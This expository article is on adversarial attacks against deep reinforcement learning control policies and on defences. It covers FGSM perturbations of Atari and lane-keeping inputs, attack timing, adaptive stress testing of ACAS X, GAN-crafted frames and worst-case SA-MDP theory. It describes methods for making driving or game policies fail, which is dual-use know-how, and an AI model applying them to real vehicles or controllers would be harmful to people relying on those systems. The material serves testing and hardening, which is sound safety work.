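# Adversarial training of deep reinforcement learning policies for critical applications

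## Deep reinforcement learning and why its policies are fragile

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a series of decisions. The network picks an action, a rule scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. The trained network, called a policy, maps input from a sensor or a screen to an action or to probabilities over actions. Such policies play video games, steer cars and control robots, and engineers have tested them on power grids. However, they can fail after a change too small for a person to notice, or after an ordinary one such as a shift in the light. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers deliberately disturb the policy while it learns so that it can withstand disturbances in use. In *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*,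 Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020) argue that these policies should not be used in smart grids, traffic control or autonomous vehicles until this weakness is fixed.

### A car that keeps its lane

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, to follow 250 metres of private road. Their set-up illustrates most of the terms used in this section.

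The *state* of the car and its surroundings includes position, heading, speed, tyre grip and the light on the road. The policy receives only an *observation*, here the image from one forward-facing camera together with the measured speed and steering angle. It uses the observation to compute an *action*, which consists of a steering angle and a target speed. The car then moves into a new state, and the policy receives a *reward*, a single number for that step. Kendall and colleagues used forward speed as the reward and ended the episode (one run from start to finish) when the safety driver took over.

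Other lane-keeping studies reward the car for staying close to the centre line. *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025), for example, uses the formula 1 − |Δx|/d, where Δx is the car's sideways offset from the line and d is a fixed scale. If d is one metre and the car is 0, 0.2 and 0.5 metres off centre over three steps, the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.5.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, the value Kendall and colleagues used, the return for those three steps is 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 2.125. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected return, so the policy should accept a poor reward now if it leads to better ones later.

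A *value function* forecasts the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the policy acts from there on, and Q(s, a) is the same forecast when the first action is a, whatever the policy would have chosen. The forecasts at neighbouring steps have to agree with each other, which gives the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,\right]$$

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. In the Twizy, V corresponds roughly to the distance the car will travel before the safety driver steps in. It is high in the middle of a straight lane and low with a wheel over the line.

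The car learned quickly. After 35 training episodes and 37 minutes, a policy working from raw pixels needed one intervention on the route. A policy working from a compressed version of the image needed none after 11 episodes and 15 minutes, whereas driving straight ahead led to 11 interventions. But the training covered only one road, one car, one camera position, and speeds up to 10 km/h, and the reward gives the network no information about how to act on images unlike those it trained on.

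### DQN and PPO

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is one of two training algorithms that recur throughout the research on robustness. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced it. DQN learns action values, called Q-values. The network takes in the last four screen images and outputs one Q-value for each available action. For a step from its stored experience, the algorithm compares Q(s, a), the value of the action taken, with the reward that followed plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. It then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap. In use, the policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

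PPO, or proximal policy optimization, adjusts action probabilities directly. It runs the current policy for a while and estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training objective that gives no extra credit for moving a probability more than about 20% in one round. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this restriction on credit and −0.39 without it. PPO can handle continuous actions such as steering angles, which basic DQN cannot, and *CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used it to keep a small camera-guided robot in its lane.

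The usual test tasks are Atari games and simulated robot control. The Atari tasks are 1980s video games such as Pong, which researchers run through *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a software interface to hundreds of them. The policy observes the screen and chooses a joystick move. The robot-control tasks use the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the standard library *Gymnasium* (2024) includes eleven of them. In a typical one, the policy receives joint angles and velocities and sets the torques that move a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker forward. Both kinds of task are easy to run thousands of times, but they are very different from critical applications such as driving or operating a substation, and failure in them harms nobody.

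### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network gives a wrong output. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had discovered the effect in image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then found a way to produce such inputs in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

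$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here x is the input, θ the network's weights, y the correct output, and J the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether slightly raising or lowering each input number increases the loss. FGSM moves every input number in the direction that increases the loss by the same amount ε, the *attack budget*, which is the largest change the adversary may make to any one number.

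Reinforcement learning does not supply a correct action for each input, so FGSM needs a substitute for the label y. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses the action the policy ranks highest. FGSM then perturbs the input to make the policy less likely to choose that action.

A simplified lane-keeping policy could choose its steering direction from a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. The camera image has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02. The policy steers left if the sum is positive and right if it is negative. The current sum is +0.5, and left is correct. An adversary can change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.004, about one grey level out of 256. It darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by this amount. Each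 change lowers the sum by only 0.004 × 0.02 = 0.00008, but all 7,056 together lower it by about 0.56, to −0.06, and the car steers right.

Random noise of the same size would have little effect. If each pixel moved up or down by 0.004 with equal probability, most of the changes would cancel, and the sum would typically shift by about 0.007. Real policies are also much less sensitive to random noise than to adversarial changes. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected a Pong policy, while FGSM impaired it with a budget of 0.001.

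Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this adding-up, arguing that networks behave too much like the simple sum above. A network built from piecewise-linear units splits its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one, so their explanation predicts that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found them in different regions, with more boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which casts some doubt on the explanation. The attack works whichever explanation is right, but the multiplication example can't be taken as a full theory of why deep networks fail.

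### The first attacks on policies

Four papers in the first five months of 2017 applied adversarial examples to reinforcement learning, all using video games. In January, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) showed that DQN was vulnerable to them and described an attack on the learning process. The attacker alters the game frames that a Pong-playing agent receives during training, so that the agent learns the behaviour the attacker wants.

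Huang and colleagues followed in February with attacks on already trained policies. They trained policies on four Atari games with three algorithms and applied FGSM to every frame. A perturbation budget of 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. An attacker without access to the victim's network could still do harm, though less, by computing perturbations on a separately trained policy. When the adversary was allowed to change a few pixels by a lot instead of all of them by a little, the best attack in one Pong frame was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

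The 0.001 result has limited relevance to physical attacks, because a change that small disappears when the image is converted back to the ordinary 8-bit format. An attacker would have to write the change directly into the network's input and could not produce it with a sticker or a lamp in front of the camera.

### Why a wrong action costs more than a wrong label

A policy's action changes the state it has to deal with next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Suppose a disturbance turns the Twizy five degrees off course at 10 km/h and the policy then steers straight. The car drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres each second and is almost a metre off after four seconds. By then the camera shows the lane from an angle that a competent driver rarely produces, so training included few images like it, and the policy's next action is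 more likely to be wrong too.

But a policy also gets many chances to correct itself, and many wrong actions do no harm. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) give an example from Pong in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Perturbing a frame when the ball was far from the paddle had no effect on the score, but perturbing one just as the ball was arriving changed "up" to "down", and the player missed. They built an attack that perturbs frames only when the policy strongly prefers one action over another. Across five games, it did as much damage as perturbing every frame while perturbing only a quarter as many. Kos and Song used the value function to time their attack, perturbing only frames with a high predicted return. Perturbing about 120 frames per episode chosen this way did far more harm than perturbing about 125 evenly spaced ones.

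So the share of wrong actions is a poor measure of a policy's robustness. A controller that errs on 1% of frames may be harmless or lethal, depending on which frames they are. Lin and colleagues also showed that an adversary can plan ahead. They predicted future frames and chose each perturbation to trigger the next move in a plan, which steered game-playing agents into a state of the attacker's choosing more than 70% of the time.

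### Where disturbances come from

The attacks of 2017 altered observations, but a disturbance can also alter the dynamics, the rules by which an action leads to the next state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the two. An altered observation does harm only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas altered dynamics affect the car directly. On ice, for example, a steering command that would be right on a dry road produces the wrong path, which changes all the states that follow.

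Disturbed actions count as a change in dynamics under this scheme, since the machine executes a different action from the one the policy outputs. Other agents are also part of the dynamics the policy faces, but they are worth treating separately because they can react to what the policy does.

| Entry point | Malicious attack on a lane-keeping car | Natural adversarial condition |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Paint on the road, a laser pointed at the camera | Low sun, a dirty lens, a camera knocked out of line |
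| Actions | Forged steering commands | A worn or slow steering motor |
| Physical dynamics | Oil poured on a bend | Ice, a crosswind, a heavy load |
| Other agents | A driver who swerves to force a mistake | A driver who drifts across the line |

An attacker can also tamper with rewards or with the network itself. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the main targets. Corrupted rewards are a danger during training, but a finished policy no longer uses rewards, so Schott and colleagues exclude them from the problem of robustness in use.

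A *natural adversarial condition* is a disturbance that can occur without an attacker and that makes the policy fail. An attacker searches for the most harmful disturbance, and may need access to the network or a copy of it to find one. Natural conditions are not chosen to cause harm, but they can be much larger disturbances. For example, low sun can turn a whole patch of the image white, changing pixels by hundreds of times the budgets in the 2017 attacks. A policy may withstand every change of 0.004 per pixel but fail in glare, or cope with glare but fail under FGSM. An attack also requires someone with the skill and a reason to carry it out, whereas a car that drives for enough winters will meet ice. Developers can search for natural failures as deliberately as an attacker searches for harmful pixels, so the word *adversary* covers any procedure that chooses disturbances to lower the policy's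 return, whether it represents an attacker or chance conditions.

### The idea of adversarial training

Adversarial training puts that adversary into the training process. While the policy learns to raise its return, the adversary picks disturbances, within a set limit, that lower it, and the policy learns from the resulting episodes. A policy trained this way is a *hardened* policy, and one trained without any adversary or robustness penalty is a *standard* policy. The idea came from classifiers, where Goodfellow and colleagues cut one network's error rate on FGSM images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such images. Training on random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from choosing harmful changes. Kos and Song tried a simple version on their Pong player in 2017. After retraining under FGSM, it withstood FGSM even with larger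 budgets than it had trained on, but they warned that other kinds of attack might still succeed. When they mapped which action the retrained policy chose for slightly different versions of one frame, the map was at least as fragmented as before. Schott and colleagues point out that if the adversary has no limit, the policy ends up choosing its actions at random, since no choice is better than another in every possible world.

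## How developers find natural adversarial conditions

A failure is natural if the environment can produce the disturbances behind it and a developer can estimate how probable they are. Developers need to know which failures are likely because almost any system fails if the disturbances are extreme enough. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, and a list of such cases would not help developers improve a policy.

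The probabilities come from a disturbance model, which specifies how often each gust, sensor error or movement of another vehicle occurs. Engineers write it from expert knowledge or fit it to recorded data. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) instead limits its search for failures to the range of situations the policy trained on. It argues that the early pixel attacks pushed policies far outside that range, where failure is expected.

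Developers can look for natural failures by running the simulator with random disturbances. If a policy fails once in a million runs, though, they will need about a million runs to see one failure, and they will learn little from the rest.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) replaces the waiting with a search. Reinforcement learning trains a second agent, the searcher, to make the system under test fail. At each step the searcher picks a disturbance, the system responds, and the simulator moves on. The searcher treats the simulator as a black box: it can reset it, advance it by one step and check whether the run has ended. The simulator returns the probability of the latest disturbance, whether a failure has occurred and how close the run came to one. Lee and colleagues turn these outputs into a reward:

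$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a large bonus, d is the miss distance (for example, how far the car stayed from the edge of the road), and p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in state s. The formula uses a logarithm because reinforcement learning maximizes a sum, whereas the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms also maximizes that product, so the searcher with the highest return has found the most likely path to failure.

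Suppose a lane-keeping car can leave the road in two ways. In the first, a gust, a steering delay and a patch of glare all occur in one run, each independently with probability 1 in 100. In the second, a single blinding reflection is enough, with probability 1 in 10,000. Each 1-in-100 disturbance lowers the searcher's return by 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.6), so the three together lower it by 13.8, while the reflection lowers it by 9.2. If R_E is 100 and the remaining steps subtract almost nothing, the returns are 86.2 and 90.8, and the search selects the reflection. This is the right choice because the reflection is a hundred times more likely than the three disturbances occurring together, which happens once in a million runs. An undisturbed run that passes half a metre from the edge earns about −0.5, so the searcher does far better by finding either failure than by finding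 none.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. This applies only to individual paths, and only if the search has not got stuck on a less likely failure, which they acknowledge can happen. If 200 different combinations of conditions could each run a car off the road, and each had a one-in-a-million chance, together they would be twice as likely as a single failure with a one-in-10,000 chance. One of their examples tests a neural policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that balances a pole on a moving cart. The search algorithm pushes the cart sideways, and each push is penalized according to how unlikely it is under the distribution of natural forces.

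Many industrial simulators don't expose their internal state. To search for disturbances in these simulators, Lee and colleagues had the searcher choose random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random-number generator, instead of the disturbances. A given seed always produces the same disturbance in the same state, so anyone can replay a run from its list of seeds. The searcher uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences. It devotes most of its runs to branches that have produced high returns, adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried, and finishes each new branch with random seeds.

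Later variants guide the search differently. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives a reward only for the whole episode, and *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) steers the search with dangerous states that experts identified.

### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and issues instructions to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the existing system, TCAS. ACAS X is not a deep reinforcement learning policy, but the method is the same for both because AST doesn't require access to the internals of the system being tested.

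Each two-aircraft search began with the aircraft on a realistic course towards a conflict, drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. Each three-aircraft search began with the aircraft evenly spaced on a circle and heading for its centre. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and each later one after three. The searcher controlled the rest of their flying, including all turns. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

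The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time as the two-aircraft search found none. The encounters were chosen to be dangerous and the search then made them worse, so the 18% is not an accident rate. When a search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the search had missed something.

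Several failures resulted from timing. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot began the recommended climb from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and then the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The ACAS X team already knew about this fault and was working on it. The search found it independently, which is good evidence that the search can find real faults.

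The differential version of AST looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. It runs two simulators side by side from the same seeds and rewards the searcher when the system under test fails and the baseline does not. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, ACAS X allowed a near collision that TCAS avoided. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X also did better in large random simulations, where its probability of a near collision was 17% to 54% lower than that of TCAS. One reason for the 28 failures is that ACAS X warns later, which spares pilots unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The same search could compare a hardened policy with a standard one and find ordinary conditions in which hardening has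 made the policy worse.

### A failure hidden in the road markings

Camera images make the search harder because they have so many pixels to disturb. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) reduced the search's choice at each step to a single number, the strength and direction of the disturbance. A verification tool then computed the pixel changes that would affect the steering most. The paper tested the method on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. The network learned from labelled images instead of rewards, but as with a policy, each of its steering errors changes the next image.

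In 400 random runs, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The search still found changes of 0.028 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that steered it off the taxiway. When slightly larger changes were allowed, those it found turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. Simulations from other starting points showed that this manoeuvre worked only when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes.

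The pixel changes were not natural by the definition above. Julian and colleagues assumed that small changes are more likely than large ones, without measuring how often either occurs. But the gaps between the dashes are real, and a skid mark or a puddle in the wrong place might expose the same weakness.

### Scenarios from crash records

AST searches within a scene that someone has set up, such as a pedestrian at a crossing. If nobody includes roadworks, the search won't find failures that involve them. Crash records contain scenes that developers may not have thought of, and because those scenes happened, we know the environment can produce them. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that crash records are also cheap.

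Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, began with 2,295 crash reports from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. They dropped reports with censored descriptions or movements that their simulator could not easily reproduce, which left 235. They sorted these into 20 groups, and a language model wrote one simulator scenario for each group. Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched their group's road type, vehicle movements and roadworks. The driver under test followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy. It avoided head-on collisions but often hit traffic cones and had side collisions. Four scenarios produced a collision before any tuning, and all four contained roadworks, although one included them by mistake. Only 9 of the 235 crashes had happened at roadworks, so a test suite built around the most common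 crashes could easily have missed the driver's weakness there.

The scenarios are only partly based on real crashes. When a report gave no useful description, the language model invented one, and it added sudden braking because the simulator supported that behaviour. *TRACE* (2026) stays closer to the original events by rebuilding reported crashes on real road layouts from OpenStreetMap.

Videos of real crashes are another source. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced about 1,000 surveillance videos of crashes to 144 usable scenarios and extracted the paths of 385 road users. They used these paths and a large set of everyday driving logs to train a network to recognize unsafe driving. To create a test, the program uses a traffic model to propose 32 paths for another vehicle, keeps the six that come closest to the policy's car, and chooses the one that most resembles known unsafe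 driving. The resulting cut-ins and glancing collisions look more plausible than the ramming that earlier generators often produced.

None of these methods estimates a probability. A crash record shows that something happened once, but a developer would also need to know how many similar situations ended without a crash.

### Generated images that look natural

Generative models can alter an image without leaving the speckled noise typical of FGSM. The best-known kind is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) introduces advRL-GAN, an attack based on this principle.

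The attacking agent compresses the current game frame into a short list of numbers, shifts them slightly and passes them to the generator, which turns them back into a frame. The victim acts on the altered frame, and the attacking agent receives the negative of the victim's reward, so it learns from the victim's behaviour without access to the victim network's weights. Three penalties also push the victim towards its lowest-ranked action, keep the compressed numbers within a normal range and keep the pixel changes small.

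On the game Breakout, the attack cut the victim's average score from 346 to 38. On Pong, the score fell from 20.6 to −12.1, whereas FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute network left it at 19.5 or more. The attack concentrated its changes around the ball and paddle. Removing the discriminator made the attack more damaging in three of six games but also made the changes larger, so making the changes look natural can weaken the attack.

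Frames altered by a GAN are natural only in appearance. Nothing ensures that the game could ever display them, and the method doesn't estimate how likely they are, so a developer cannot tell whether the failures would occur in use. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) ensures that every observation comes from the environment by training opponents that can influence a policy only through their own movements. Changes in brightness, blur and rotation are cruder than a GAN's, but developers can more easily say when a real camera would encounter them.

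### When the search finds the wrong failures

The most likely failure is often not the policy's fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) ran AST on two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures it returned, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

One of the two remedies they tried changes the definition of failure, using a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules specify a minimum safe distance and what a driver must do when the gap is smaller than that. At 40 km/h, with the braking they assumed and no reaction delay, the safe distance to a stationary obstacle is about 9 metres. A collision counts as a failure only if the car broke the rules for more than a set share of the run. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the search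 found cases in which sensor noise made the car fail to stop for the pedestrian in front of it. The assumed braking and reaction time affect which failures count, so developers have to choose them carefully.

The other remedy gives the searcher extra reward for failures that differ from those it has already found. Of the 25 failures in the scene with two cars, 15 were then caused by a pedestrian, 4 involved a car braking too little for a pedestrian, and 6 involved the second car getting too close to the first. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) also aims for variety, by spreading tests evenly over the possible conditions when the hardest tasks reveal nothing.

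Rules of fault exist for driving but not for most other tasks. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, offer a more general test. They rewind the simulation from the collision by the driver's minimum reaction time and run it again, either with different settings for the driving program or with a substitute policy trained to avoid collisions. If the new run ends safely, the failure was avoidable. Settings that work may also help the developer fix the program. A neural policy has no short list of settings to vary, so using a substitute policy is more practical. The test cannot show that a failure was unavoidable, because a better driver might have escaped even if the substitute crashed.

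The share of avoidable failures varies widely with the method. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that an ideal driver acting about two seconds before impact could have prevented more than 90% of its generated accidents. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) calls a collision avoidable if, shortly beforehand, the car had 5 metres of room to the side or enough room ahead to brake to a stop. By this measure, 40% of the collisions it found with a simulator's built-in autopilot were avoidable, as were 84% of those with a learned driver. The braking rule allows no time to react, so it probably counts some crashes that no human could have prevented. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses a skilled and attentive human driver as the benchmark.

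Any error in the simulator or disturbance model also affects the search results. In the ACAS X study, some near collisions involved a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. The simulator left out the earlier traffic alert that real pilots would usually have received, so these failures are even rarer in reality than in the model.

More detailed simulators reduce such errors but run slowly. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that first searches a crude simulator and then tries to reproduce each failure in a detailed one. The second search starts just before the crash, when few steps are left to get right, and moves to earlier starting points as it succeeds. If it fails from five starting points in a row, the method discards the failure as a product of the crude simulator.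 Across four test cases, the method used between 4.7% and 44.1% as many detailed-simulator steps as a direct search. It can still miss failures that have no counterpart in the crude simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a few results from the target system to correct the predictions of an easier-to-run stand-in. This approach found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other baselines.

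### Turning a failure into training data or a test

Before using a recorded failure, a developer should check that the final policy still fails in the same case. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that failures recorded during training may be out of date because the policy has since changed, and that a search starting from known failures may find them again. It therefore reruns each case on the final policy and counts only new failures.

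Developers can then add an avoidable failure to training as a starting scene or as a disturbance for the adversary to repeat. An unavoidable failure is no use in training because no action leads to a better return. Stoler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train driving policies on their crash-like scenarios. Average success was 40.4%, versus 36.8% with one earlier scenario generator, and 42.8%, versus 39.8% with another. Crash rates hardly changed, and most of the gain came from policies leaving the road less often.

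Developers can also turn a failure they find into a regression test, which they rerun after every change to check that the old fault has not returned. Repeating the search from the same starting scene is a stricter test than replaying the original seeds. Once the retrained policy acts differently, the simulator enters different states and the same seeds can produce different disturbances, so the policy may pass a replay only because the dangerous situation never arose. A differential search against the previous version can also reveal new faults that the retraining introduced. Developers also need to keep some failures out of training, because success on a scene the policy was trained on is weak evidence that it can handle similar ones.

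## How the worst case is defined and computed

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a policy can fail. Most hardening methods instead define the worst case as the lowest return an adversary can force within a fixed limit, however improbable the disturbances are. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, defined this worst case precisely for altered observations.

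Their definition extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The extended version is the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP. It adds an adversary and a perturbation set B(s), the set of observations the adversary may show the policy in state s. Each step runs as follows:

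1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
3. The policy sees only ŝ and chooses action a with probability π(a | ŝ).
4. The reward and the next state follow from s and a, as they would without an adversary.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from a GPS reading. An error in the reading doesn't move the car, but it can make the policy steer into a wall. Their adversary knows the true state and always responds to the same state in the same way. In an older model, the *robust MDP*, the policy sees the true state and the adversary chooses how the environment responds. This model suits changes in mass or friction better than sensor errors.

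### The worst-case value of a fixed policy

For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value Ṽ(s) is the expected return from state s under the most harmful adversary allowed. It satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and R is the reward for that move. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state and reward depend on s. Because Ṽ also appears on the right-hand side of the equation, the adversary weighs the immediate loss against the harm it can do later.

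When there are few states and the dynamics are known, a computer can solve the equation by iteration. It starts from any guess for Ṽ, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Zhang and colleagues proved that each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so with γ = 0.9 the error is below 1% of its original size after 44 passes.

Larger problems need a different method, and reinforcement learning provides one. Since the policy is fixed, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary's state is s, its action is the choice of ŝ, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The chance of reaching s′ is then

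$$\hat p(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

which depends only on the current state and the adversary's action, as in any MDP. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic strategy that is best in every state. So for any fixed policy, a single adversary is the most harmful one in all states at once, and a second agent can look for it by trial and reward.

### Why no policy may be best in every state

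The policy's problem is harder than the adversary's because the policy can't observe the true state. Suppose there are two states, equally likely at every step whatever the policy does. Action a gives a reward of 1 in state 1, action b gives a reward of 1 in state 2, and the reward is otherwise 0. The discount factor is 0.9, and in either state the adversary may show the policy the other one.

Without an adversary, the best policy plays a in state 1 and b in state 2. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An adversary that swaps the observations makes it choose the wrong action every time, so its value falls to 0.

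A policy that ignores the observation and flips a coin earns 0.5 per step on average, so its value is 5 in both states. Swapping the observations doesn't affect this policy or one that always plays a. From state 1, the policy that always plays a earns 1 immediately and 0.5 per step on average afterwards, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. From state 2, it earns nothing on the first step, so its value is 4.5.

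No policy can beat 5.5 in state 1. Let p and q be the probabilities of playing a after seeing state 1 and state 2. The adversary always shows the observation that makes the right action less likely, so the policy earns min(p, q) in state 1 and 1 − max(p, q) in state 2. The average of the two is (1 − |p − q|)/2, and the worst-case value of state 1 is therefore

$$\tilde V(1) = \min(p, q) + 4.5\,(1 - |p - q|)$$

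This reaches 5.5 only if p and q are both 1, meaning that the policy always plays a. By symmetry, a policy gets 5.5 in state 2 only if it always plays b. No policy can do both, so none is best in both states. Randomness can also help here, since the coin flip is worth at least 5 in both states and no deterministic policy is.

Zhang and colleagues proved both points with a three-state example. The policy that is optimal without an adversary has a value of 100, which falls to 0 under attack, while choosing actions at random has a value of 50. Always taking the first action has a value of 100 in two of the states and 0 in the third.

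The difficulty comes from requiring one policy to be best in every state. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proved, for problems with several agents, that a best policy exists if states and actions are finite and the aim is to maximize the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states. In the two-state example, always playing a is best if every episode starts in state 1. If both starts are equally likely, every policy that ignores the observation ties at 5. Experiments usually report an average over starting states, so developers still have a goal to train for despite the negative result.

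Robust MDPs can also lack a single policy that is best from every starting point, as an example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows. The paper also describes a problem with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 or 1 in which every optimal policy that stays the same over time needs irrational probabilities, so even writing down the exact solution may be difficult.

### When a policy can be both optimal and robust

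Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argued that such conflicts are rare in practice. Swapping the observations in the two-state example is harmful because the two states call for different actions. If every observation in B(s) instead calls for the same best action as s, the policy that is optimal in clean conditions takes that action whatever the adversary shows it, so its worst-case value equals its clean value. No other policy can have a higher worst-case value, because the adversary can leave the observations unchanged.

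The 2024 paper assumed that this holds in every state. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, restricted the adversary instead. In their intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, or ISA-MDP, it may use only the observations in

$$B^*(s) = \{\hat s \in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a)\}$$

where Q* gives the action values of the optimal clean policy. In the two-state example, this leaves the adversary with nothing to do.

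The restriction's effect depends on how often B* is smaller than B. Li and colleagues proved that the two can differ only near states where two actions tie for best, or where Q* jumps and the best action changes. Smooth dynamics and rewards rule out the jumps, and in many tasks with sparse rewards the states where Q* jumps have zero volume. They conclude that both kinds of state are negligible in complex tasks.

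The ties are harder to dismiss. If Q* is continuous and the best action is "left" in one region and "right" in the next, the two actions must tie along the whole boundary between the regions. A lane-keeping car that can only steer left or right spends most of its time near such a boundary, the centre line. One mistake there loses little, because the two actions have almost the same value, but small losses can add up. If an obstacle is straight ahead, passing it on the left may be as good as passing it on the right, and an adversary that reverses the car's choice at every step can keep it heading for the obstacle.

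The assumption is also more plausible for small disturbances than for large ones. Changing each pixel by one grey level leaves a pedestrian clearly visible, so the right action is still to brake. Glare can make the same scene look like an empty road, where the right action is to keep driving. A GPS error can put a car's estimated position on the wrong side of a wall. The ISA-MDP excludes these cases, so it offers little reassurance about natural adversarial conditions.

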